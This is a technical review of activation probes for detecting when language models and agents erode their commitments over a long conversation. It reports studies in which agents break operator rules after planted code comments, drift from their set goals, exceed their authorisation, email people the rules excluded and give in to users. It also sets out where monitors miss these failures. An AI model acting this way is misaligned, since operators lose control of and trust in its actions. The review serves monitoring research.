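# Probing a language model turn by turn to detect eroding commitments

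## What a language model computes at each turn and how its commitments can erode

Turn-by-turn probing monitors a language model during a long conversation or task. A language model continues text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate some property of what the model is doing, such as whether it is still following a rule from the start of the conversation. People who build these monitors hope that the activations change before the behaviour does, which would give an operator time to intervene.

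*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of what a monitor would have to catch. The researchers set a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) to work on a payment service. Its standing instructions included a rule, made for speed, to trust the login check at the system's entrance and not call the function that rechecks the user's credentials. The agent then received twelve consecutive requests, each for a new feature. The researchers had planted comments in the code that argued against the rule, some written like a colleague's tip and others like an official inquiry. When the agent ran on GPT-5 mini, a second language model that looked for deliberate breaches of the rule found none at the first request, but by the ninth it found one in every run.

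The operator lost a rule that held at the start, although the outcome may seem right because the agent's code became safer. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to edit the code could turn an agent away from legitimate instructions in the same way.

### From text to activations

The rule stayed in the agent's instructions the whole time. To explain why it still lost influence over the agent, we need to describe briefly what the model computes.

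Software around the model joins the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any tool results into one sequence. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The context window is the longest sequence the model can process at once.

Every token begins as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then travels through a stack of layers, often several dozen. No layer overwrites it. Each one reads the vector, computes a correction and adds the correction on, and this running total is the residual stream. For the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ makes two additions:

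$$u_t = h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}(u_t)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, which a probe takes as input. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

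Attention works by comparison. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the newest token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far and turns the results into weights that sum to one, where $d$ is the length of a key:

$$w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Then it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum stops at $t$, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore don't change as new tokens arrive, and the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache.

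The activations at the words of the rule don't change during the conversation, so a monitor that reads them at turn 30 gets the same values as at turn 1, whatever the agent has done since. The activations at new tokens depend, through attention, on the whole history, including the pressure against the rule and the agent's record of keeping or breaking it. The model's weights also stay the same throughout the conversation, so apart from the random draw of each token, any difference between the model's behaviour at turn 1 and at turn 30 has to come from the context.

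On long tasks, a model may no longer have the whole history to compute from. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes episodes of hundreds of steps, in which tens of thousands of tokens follow a safety constraint given near the beginning. When a conversation grows too long, coding agents summarise it and continue from the summary, which *Is this machine playing?* (2026) calls compaction. The activations then depend on the summary, so a rule that the user gave in passing survives only if the summary contains it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that a summariser tuned to keep what the task needs may drop a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. Compaction is common in practice. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with coding agents for *ContextEcho*, a study of persona drift (changes in an assistant's manner),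 and 42 of the sessions contained at least one compaction.

### Commitments, erosion and latent variables

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A step is one action of an agent and the result it gets back. Output means the text the model writes and the actions it takes. A commitment is a rule, goal or position that the model held to at the start and that the operator expects it to keep. Erosion, which most studies call drift, is the gradual weakening of a commitment over turns or steps. The decisive step is the first one at which the output shows a breach.

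A language model's commitment to a requirement can erode even when the model can still restate it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes requirements that may remain in the context window but no longer reliably control the agent's next action. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Seven models were given a standing rule, and the conversation continued for up to twelve turns without repeating it. The conversation was then split into two copies. The model continued with the next task in one copy and had to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model restated the rule correctly. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same pattern when models refined research plans for a scripted user who kept asking for more novelty and more components. When asked separately,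 the models restated the original requirements with 97.3% accuracy, though many of their plans no longer met them.

A probe that detects whether the rule is represented somewhere in the activations might read high from the first turn to the last, even as the model stops following the rule. A more useful quantity would be closer to how strongly the rule governs the next action. This is a latent variable, meaning that it can't be observed directly in the transcript and has to be estimated, in this case from activations. The simplest estimate is a projection, the dot product $v\cdot h_t^{(\ell)}$, where $v$ is a vector of length one whose direction in activation space is taken to represent the concept. A probe reduces such numbers to a single reading per turn or step. The next section covers how researchers fit probes.

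The latent variable is a modelling assumption. The language model may not contain any single quantity that matches it, and a probe would return a number even if it didn't. Ding and colleagues define drift only as a change in observable responses and do not assume that an inner state has changed too. This seems right for all the behavioural evidence below, which shows that outputs change but not whether something inside the model shifts over several turns beforehand or whether one more planted comment triggers the change.

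### What the behavioural studies found

Developers have seen this problem in deployed systems. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

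Much of the field's controlled evidence builds on a stock-trading simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. The agent manages a portfolio with a goal set in its system prompt, such as maximising profit. It then receives news items and emails that favour a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but contain no instruction to switch. All four models tested drifted to some degree, but they date from 2024.

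Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, with ten runs per experiment. They scored drift at each step by where the money was:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{against}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

An agent scores 0 if its whole budget is in stocks that serve its goal, 1 if everything is in the opposing stocks, and 0.2 if the split is 80/20. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and both the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

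The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the correct goal. In a harder variant, where the agent had to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift.

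Two of their other results limit how far this generalises. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status, most models recovered well after taking over a drifted history under the same kind of pressure, with Qwen3-235B the exception. Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift in the trading task. GPT-5-mini had adhered imperfectly, but did so consistently once the system prompt said explicitly that the budget included stocks already held.

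Arike and colleagues concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, though they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Drift could also come from crowding, since attention weights sum to one and thousands of newer tokens compete with the rule for a share. They tested something close to this by replacing the earlier phase of the task with a meaningless message of equal length, and drift fell substantially for nearly all models and measures. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's own turns with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense turns. If their conclusion is right, a first lapse not only reveals a weakened commitment but also makes the next lapse more likely, because it stays in the context.

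Agents also abandon some constraints more readily than others. Saebo and colleagues ran each of their experiments in both directions, ten times per condition, with three models. When the rule in the payment service required the security check and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini mostly followed the rule. The same model went from no violations to nearly constant ones when comments opposed a rule to export raw user data, but it almost never broke the opposite rule, to anonymise the data. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up anonymisation under pressure and told the user so. The codebases were small and the rules somewhat contrived to force a yes-or-no choice, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between directions.

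Which constraint an agent drops can also depend on its circumstances. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) had an agent email quarterly updates for a simulated Hong Kong asset manager. The agent was allowed to email only existing clients with the right investor status and marketing consent, but a manager kept asking for more recipients. In one version of the contact database, 14 people qualified. Ignoring investor status would have raised that to 94 and ignoring consent to 140, and the agent ignored investor status. In another version, 8 people qualified. Ignoring investor status would have raised that to only 19 and ignoring consent to 140, and the agent ignored consent in all fifteen runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever constraint excludes the most people. That doesn't fit the first database well, because ignoring consent would have added more people there.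 The agent seems instead to have ignored consent only when ignoring investor status would have added too few people. On either interpretation, someone who knows only the model cannot tell in advance which commitment most needs watching.

Erosion may also be less gradual than its definition implies. Kruthof had a judge score two models turn by turn under pressure. The share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's plans that broke a requirement jumped from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then levelled off, reaching 86.8% at turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never rose above 21.1%. In Zhu and Yuan's data, the average score barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro declined clearly, losing ten points.

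Some failures called drift involve no decline. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs without being pressured, mostly by collecting too much data early on. The benchmark includes the temptation on purpose, so these are not rates for ordinary use. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that rule violations across four models rose from 29.2% without prompts to keep going to 58.3% with them. This comparison shows the effect of pressure but doesn't test whether late steps are worse than early ones.

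### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Kruthof's study provides counts of both errors, because human raters checked 109 of the plans that a language model had judged from the text.

| | Judge raised an alarm | Judge raised no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters found a violation | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Raters found no violation | 2 | 77 | 79 |

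The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm, here 25 of 30, or 83%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do raise one, here 2 of 79, or 2.5%. Both rates depend on the alarm threshold. This judge scored plans from 0 to 4, and a score of 2 or less raised an alarm. A higher cutoff would have caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. Even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false when violations are rare. If only one plan in a thousand contained a violation, the same judge would raise about 25 false alarms per thousand plans and would probably still miss the violation.

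Researchers often report AUROC instead, because it does not depend on a particular threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 1. The judge in the table, treated as a yes-or-no alarm, has an AUROC of 0.57.

None of these measures takes timing into account. A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.95 by recognising violations already in the text, which is no use as a warning. Someone building a turn-by-turn monitor needs to know whether the probe's reading changes before the output does, and by enough turns to act on. The lead time is the number of turns or steps between the alarm and the decisive step.

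A probe also has to outperform simpler sources of warning. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent's searches spread beyond the eligible clients in every run under pressure, but it emailed ineligible people in only 2 of 15 runs after three messages from the manager and in 4 of 15 after six. Anyone reading the search log would have been warned without examining the model's activations. Any result for a probe therefore needs to be compared with a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the same conversation as text.

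A monitor may have little time to detect drift. In Kruthof's study, among the runs under pressure that an automated auditor classed as drifting, 72% had their first flag by turn 2. A monitor that needs three turns to establish a baseline would start too late to catch the first flag in most of these runs.

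## Choosing what to track and fitting a probe for it

A probe detects only the property its builder trained it on, so the first decision is which property to track. The coding agent on the payment service broke its operator's rule by adding a security check, but nothing it wrote was harmful. A probe for harmful intent, though a sensible choice, would probably have given the same low reading at the ninth request as at the first.

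### What each property would miss

Harmful intent is a suitable thing to track when a user gradually talks a model into giving dangerous help. It is less useful for detecting when a model breaks a standing rule, because these rules often forbid things that are harmless in themselves. For instance, the asset manager's agent sent an ordinary quarterly update to ineligible people.

A monitor could instead track how far the model has moved from its default persona, the assistant manner it starts with. The Assistant Axis, covered in a later section, is a direction for measuring this. The measurement would change when a model slides into a role, but it could miss an agent that breaks a rule in its usual manner. It could also set off the alarm when a user asks for pirate jokes, even though no commitment is at stake.

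An honesty probe tests for a gap between what the model represents as true and what it tells the user. It might catch an agent that breaks a rule and hides it, but not one that breaks a rule openly, as Grok Code Fast 1 did with an anonymisation rule.

A factual position is worth tracking when the model has answered correctly and the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that separates giving in from holding firm. Their questions have known answers, so breaches are easy to label. But in ordinary use the user is sometimes right, and a monitor would have to distinguish giving in from accepting a correction.

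Whether an action is authorised comes closest to what an agent's operator wants to know. This is hard to detect because the same action can be allowed in one conversation and forbidden in another. A probe for it would miss harm that someone with authority had approved, and it wouldn't help with a chatbot that abandons a correct answer. It still seems the best starting point for an agent under standing rules, since the other properties can all look normal while the agent exceeds its permissions.

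### Goals that go missing and goals that lose their object

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes a goal that has dropped out of the model's context from one that is still there but no longer tied to the object it is about. In the first case, the summary of a long session might omit the rule that clients must have consented to marketing, which leaves the agent with no rule to follow. In the second, the rule might still be in the context, but the agent checks it against last year's client list.

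A monitor can detect a missing rule without a probe by searching the context for the rule after each summary. A misapplied rule is harder to detect because the model still represents it, so a probe for the rule alone would give a normal reading. Detecting this failure takes a probe for how the model relates the rule to its object and to the action.

Arjmandi's experiment gives the distinction little support. The agent plays puzzle games while ordinary code stores a plan and supplies it to the model. The agent departed from the plan at essentially every scored action when the store was off, and at none when it was on. But with the store off, the agent never saw the plan used for scoring, so it couldn't be expected to follow it. Only two runs on one game produced a score. The experiment also couldn't show misapplied goals, because code rather than the model matched actions to objects. The distinction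 is still useful for deciding what to probe.

### Reading unsafe tool use from activations

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested whether activations show that an action doesn't fit its setting. They started with guard models, which are separate language models that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. Guards mostly look for harmful content, which is visible in a single message, but whether tool use is safe depends on the rest of the interaction. For example, if a user asks an agent only to check an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment is unauthorised even if the vendor and amount are right and every message looks harmless.

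To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers took 180 pairs of agent transcripts that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent passes the user's password to a login tool. The safe version names the tool's two inputs "username" and "password". The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and omits their descriptions, so nothing indicates which one takes the password. For harmful content, the researchers used 258 pairs that shared a scenario and tools but differed in what the agent said or did.

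They then measured how often the unsafe member of a pair got the higher score, where chance is 0.5. The outputs of three guards scored above 0.7 on harmful content but at or below chance on unsafe tool use. Yet a direction computed from the same guards' activations correctly ranked up to 94% of unseen tool-use pairs, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last layer, where a guard produces its verdict.

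To test whether the direction detected a degraded tool description anywhere in the transcript, the researchers made the same edit, as a control, to a tool that the agent never called. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy was 0.98 when the agent called the edited tool and 0.54 in the control. The activations therefore link a call to the description of its tool. This is narrower than detecting unsafe tool use in general, because none of these pairs resembles the invoice case, where the user's permission is missing.

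The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to zero through most layers. Noise doesn't explain this, since directions from two halves of the same set of pairs had cosines of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. But the pairs for the two risks came from different datasets, so format could have contributed. Jiao and Anderson therefore took both risks from a single dataset, removed the direction separating all unsafe transcripts from safe ones, and fitted a new probe for each risk. Each probe had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because if the shared direction was a difference of means, removing it forces the two remaining mean differences to point in opposite directions, which would produce scores below 0.5 on the other risk whatever the model represents.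 A simpler test is more informative. In all three guards, a direction fitted on one risk ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own, so someone who wants to catch both risks should train on both.

The researchers then ran complete transcripts through a general-purpose model with fixed weights and fitted a small classifier, called TACIT, to the activations. They trained it on six benchmarks together, then repeated the test with each benchmark left out of training in turn. The scores below are mean macro-F1 in percent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the unsafe and safe classes.

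| Classifier | All six benchmarks in training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard, used as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer version, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer version, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to performance in a new deployment. In that column, the best version leads the best guard by less than 5 points, down from 24, and the linear probe on Llama scores below that guard.

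TACIT also provides little evidence about whether an agent's own activations give early warning. It reads the activations of its own model, and one benchmark contains transcripts from five other agents, including GPT-4o, so everything it uses is in the text. When Jiao and Anderson retrained all the weights of the same models to output "safe" or "unsafe", the scores were 84.2 for Qwen and 85.8 for Llama, close to TACIT's best. TACIT's main advantage is that it trains far fewer parameters and generates no text to reach a verdict.

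### Labelling the examples

TACIT's labels mark a whole transcript as unsafe if any step is unsafe. A case study by Jiao and Anderson shows why a turn-by-turn monitor needs finer labels. A patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them on its own. TACIT's score was 0.81 at the patient's request, above the alarm threshold of 0.5, before the agent had done anything.

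The simplest label for a turn records whether the reply kept or broke the commitment. A probe fitted to such labels learns to recognise breaches. Early warning needs a label based on later turns, such as one that marks a turn as positive if the first breach comes within the next three turns. The builder should then leave out all turns from the breach onwards, or the probe can learn from the visible failure.

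The positive and negative examples should differ as little as possible apart from the property being tracked. If all the eroded examples come from conversations with a pushy user and all the committed ones from calm conversations, the probe can score perfectly by detecting pushiness. Aamir and Bin Adil made nearly this comparison to check that their method could find a direction at all. A direction separating conversations with an objection from those without one reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. A direction for giving in to the objection reached at most 0.778 in any model.

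They got the second figure from matched examples. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and the user then objected in one of four ways: expressing plain doubt, citing an expert, expressing distress or appealing to what others think. They kept only questions on which the same model gave in to some objections and resisted others, and compared activations within each question. This keeps the probe from learning which questions are hard. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the others, and checked that these directions did better than ones fitted to shuffled labels.

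Without such matching, a high score can be meaningless. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo and colleagues found that probes could separate three kinds of reasoning with perfect accuracy. But each kind came from a different dataset, and accuracy fell to chance once they controlled for format. Difficult negative examples also help. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe to detect sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In 29% of their negative examples, the model agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify those examples.

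Labels contain errors. In Kruthof's study, two language models judged the same research plans for whether GPT-5.4 had broken or stretched a requirement it could restate. Under pressure, the rate was 7.9% of runs according to one judge and 42.1% according to the other. Most of the difference comes from how strictly each judge treated plans that stretched a requirement without clearly breaking it. Anyone labelling turns should decide in advance how to label such cases and have people check a sample. Aamir and Bin Adil checked 200 replies and agreed with their automated judge on 81% of them. They also found that running the same model with less precise arithmetic changed about one label in ten.

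### Choosing a token and a layer

Each turn yields one activation per token and layer, and the builder has to choose among them. The activation at the last token before the reply can reflect the whole conversation so far, so a reading there forecasts the reply. Aamir and Bin Adil used this position. Activations at tokens in the reply show more directly what the model is doing, but they are available only as the model generates the text. The next section covers how to combine many tokens into one reading.

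Some tokens reveal the label. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio used a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive, followed by a true statement cut off five words before its end. They trained only on the tokens of the unfinished statement, which were the same in both versions. If they had included the system prompt, the probe could have learned to detect just the word "deceptive".

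No rule gives the best layer in advance, so the usual method is to fit a probe at several layers, choose one on validation data, and then test it once on conversations not used in the choice. All turns of a conversation must stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring turns share most of their text. TACIT's linear probe on Qwen3-4B did best at layer 22 of 36, with a validation score of 80.9 compared with 79.0 at the last layer. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer depended on both the behaviour and the data.

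### Computing the direction

The simplest method averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. Let $\mu_C$ be the mean activation of the committed examples and $\mu_E$ that of the eroded ones. The direction $v$, the reading $r$ for a new activation $h$ and the threshold $c$ are

$$v=\frac{\mu_C-\mu_E}{\lVert \mu_C-\mu_E\rVert},\qquad r=v\cdot h,\qquad c=\tfrac12\,v\cdot(\mu_C+\mu_E).$$

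A reading below $c$ falls on the eroded side. In practice, the builder would adjust the threshold to get an acceptable false positive rate.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the committed mean is $(3,1)$, and the eroded mean is $(1,2)$. The difference is $(2,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt5$, so $v=(2,-1)/\sqrt5$. The committed mean projects to $(6-1)/\sqrt5\approx2.24$ and the eroded mean to $(2-2)/\sqrt5=0$, so the midpoint is about 1.12. A new activation $(1.5,1.0)$ projects to $(3-1)/\sqrt5\approx0.89$, which is below the midpoint and therefore on the eroded side.

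Logistic regression instead looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that predict the labels well. It turns a score into the probability that the example is committed:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

and minimises

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for committed examples and 0 for eroded ones. The last term penalises large weights, which is called regularisation. It is needed because an activation has thousands of dimensions and there may be only a few hundred examples. Builders usually rescale each dimension to mean zero and variance one beforehand, using the training data only.

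The two methods can disagree because logistic regression accounts for how widely the examples scatter. Suppose both groups in the example above have a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation. The second number is then the more reliable guide. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of $(2/4,\,-1/0.25)=(0.5,-4)$. Logistic regression would approach this direction, given enough normally distributed examples and little regularisation. Measured from the point halfway between the means, $(2,1.5)$, the new activation now scores $0.5(-0.5)-4(-0.5)=1.75$, which is on the committed side, so it would not raise the alarm that it raises under the other method.

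Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), treat this tilt as a weakness when the aim is to find the direction of the concept itself. They found that the difference of means classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression, and that the directions it produced had more influence on the model's output. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering (changing behaviour by altering activations). For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. Both methods take little compute once the activations are available, so a builder can fit both and compare them on held-out conversations.

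These methods predate the current work on drift. Zou and colleagues popularised the general approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which treats patterns across many neurons, rather than single neurons, as the thing to study. They divided the work into reading a concept from the activations and controlling behaviour through it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes their reading method. The researcher puts different texts into a template that asks how much of a concept, such as honesty, each one contains, and records the activations. Subtracting these activations in pairs gives a set of difference vectors, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which they vary most:

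$$v=\mathrm{PCA}\big(A^{(i)}-A^{(j)}\big)$$

PCA needs no labels, but someone still has to work out which end of the direction corresponds to more of the concept. If the texts differ more in length or topic than in honesty, PCA may pick out that difference instead.

### Persona vectors

Writing contrasting examples by hand for every property takes time. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that automates this, given only a character trait's name and a short description. It generates prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite, collects the model's responses, and takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations as the trait's vector. The researchers applied it to Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding a vector to the activations produced more of the trait, which shows that the vectors can causally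 affect the model's behavior.

In the monitoring experiment, the model answered various questions under system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the vector rose before the response began and predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. This is promising for a monitor that reads the last token before a reply. But the system prompts openly discouraged or encouraged the trait, so anyone who read them could have made much the same prediction. The experiment did not test gradual drift, where no single message asks for the change.

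A short summary of the work, also called *Persona vectors*, suggests that a persona may be a latent factor that lasts for many tokens, so that recent expression of a trait predicts its expression in the near future. Turn-by-turn monitoring depends on something like this being true, but the summary offers it only as a possible explanation.

### How many examples a probe needs

An operator may have thousands of harmless conversations and only a few in which a commitment eroded. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonest answers in this situation. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With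 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007, respectively.

Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. When the synthetic examples reached ten or twenty times the real number, performance fell, perhaps because the probes learned that model's style. The benefit of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the probes caught slightly fewer positives at a 1% false positive rate.

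Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and a probe for erosion may need more examples than one for spam. The number of conversations matters more than the number of turns, because ten eroded turns from one conversation share most of their text and may be worth little more than one example.

### When a nonlinear probe helps

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's dimensions with fixed weights, so it can't capture interactions between them. Suppose one dimension is $+1$ if the user authorised an email to client A and $-1$ if they authorised one to client B, and another is $+1$ if the agent is writing to A and $-1$ if it is writing to B. The action matches the authorisation when the product of the two is $+1$. No weighted sum of the two dimensions separates matches from mismatches, but a probe that includes their product can. A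 linear probe would still work if the model had already computed the match and represented it along its own direction. The tool-use pairs suggest that models represent the match between a tool call and the tool's description this way.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, measured how much nonlinear probes gain on harmful prompts. They extended the linear score with products of up to five dimensions:

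$$s=b+w\cdot h+h^{\top}Wh+\dots$$

where the matrix $W$ holds a weight for each pair of dimensions. The average gains were small. The F1 score on the test set rose from 88.03 to 88.86 for Gemma 3 27B and from 85.53 to 85.57 for Qwen3-30B. The largest gain among the four models, for gpt-oss-20b, was from 86.70 to 88.05. Small neural networks did no better. For some categories of harm, however, accuracy improved by up to 10% over a linear probe.

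Oldfield and colleagues trained and tuned on almost 87,000 labelled prompts. They did not test small datasets, where they expect a greater risk of overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples). With a few hundred labelled turns, a linear probe is the safer choice unless it fails on held-out conversations and the property depends on whether two things match.

### Information the model may not use

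A probe can read a property accurately even if the property has no effect on what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons: the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the property, or later layers may never use the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separated true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. They listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and the features that most strongly affected the model's "true" or "false" answer, and only about 12% appeared on both lists. Removing the shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features found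 only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18%.

The weights of a probe are therefore weak evidence about how a model reaches its answer. They can also be unstable. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the same task with different amounts of regularisation. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most heavily weighted features under the strongest regularisation barely overlapped with those of the unregularised probe.

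A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the information it reads, provided that this information keeps accompanying erosion in the conversations being monitored. Removing the probe's direction and checking whether behaviour changes is a direct test of whether the model uses it. Aamir and Bin Adil ran this test for giving in to objections. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, removing it cut the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter. Removal had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction was also weaker. They conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters to the model, although three models is a small sample. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three-quarters of the switching remained, so most of the behaviour does not depend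 on the direction that the probe reads.

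## Turning probe scores into a signal across turns

A probe scores every token it reads, so a reply of 400 tokens yields 400 scores. An operator needs a single score for each turn and a rule for deciding when a series of these scores justifies an alarm.

### Pooling the tokens of a turn

Let $s_j=w\cdot h_j+b$ be the probe's score for token $j$ in a turn of $n$ tokens. Combining these scores into one number is called pooling. Most pooling methods come from work on probes that score high when something is wrong, so if a probe scores high when the commitment is holding, its scores need their sign reversed before pooling.

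The simplest method is the mean:

$$r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

It uses every token, but a short signal in a long text almost disappears. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, met this problem when screening prompts for requests about biological weapons. They switched to an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent tokens the most weight, and used its highest value:

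$$e_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)e_{j-1},\qquad e_0=0,\qquad r=\max_j e_j$$

They first converted each score to a value between 0 and 1, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Each token then counts half as much as the one after it, so the average depends mostly on the last few tokens.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried the maximum of rolling means. It averages every window of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

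$$r=\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}s_{i+t}$$

They used windows of 40 tokens. They also tested attention weighting, in which the probe learns one vector $q$ that sets each token's weight and another vector $v$ that sets its score:

$$r=\sum_{j}\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_j)}{\sum_k\exp(q\cdot h_k)}\,(v\cdot h_j)$$

Google DeepMind researchers replaced the weighted average with a maximum. In the MultiMax probe of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a small network first turns each activation into a vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ learned vectors $v_k$ then picks out its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

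$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_k\cdot y_j)$$

Suppose ten consecutive tokens score 1 because the agent is deciding to break a rule, and all other tokens score 0. The table below gives the reading for this signal in a short and a long text, and for a single token that scores 1 by accident. In the attention row, the weight of a token that scores 1 is assumed to be $e^5$ (about 148) times that of a token that scores 0.

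| Method | Ten-token signal in 1,000 tokens | Same signal in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| EMA, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means, $T=40$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
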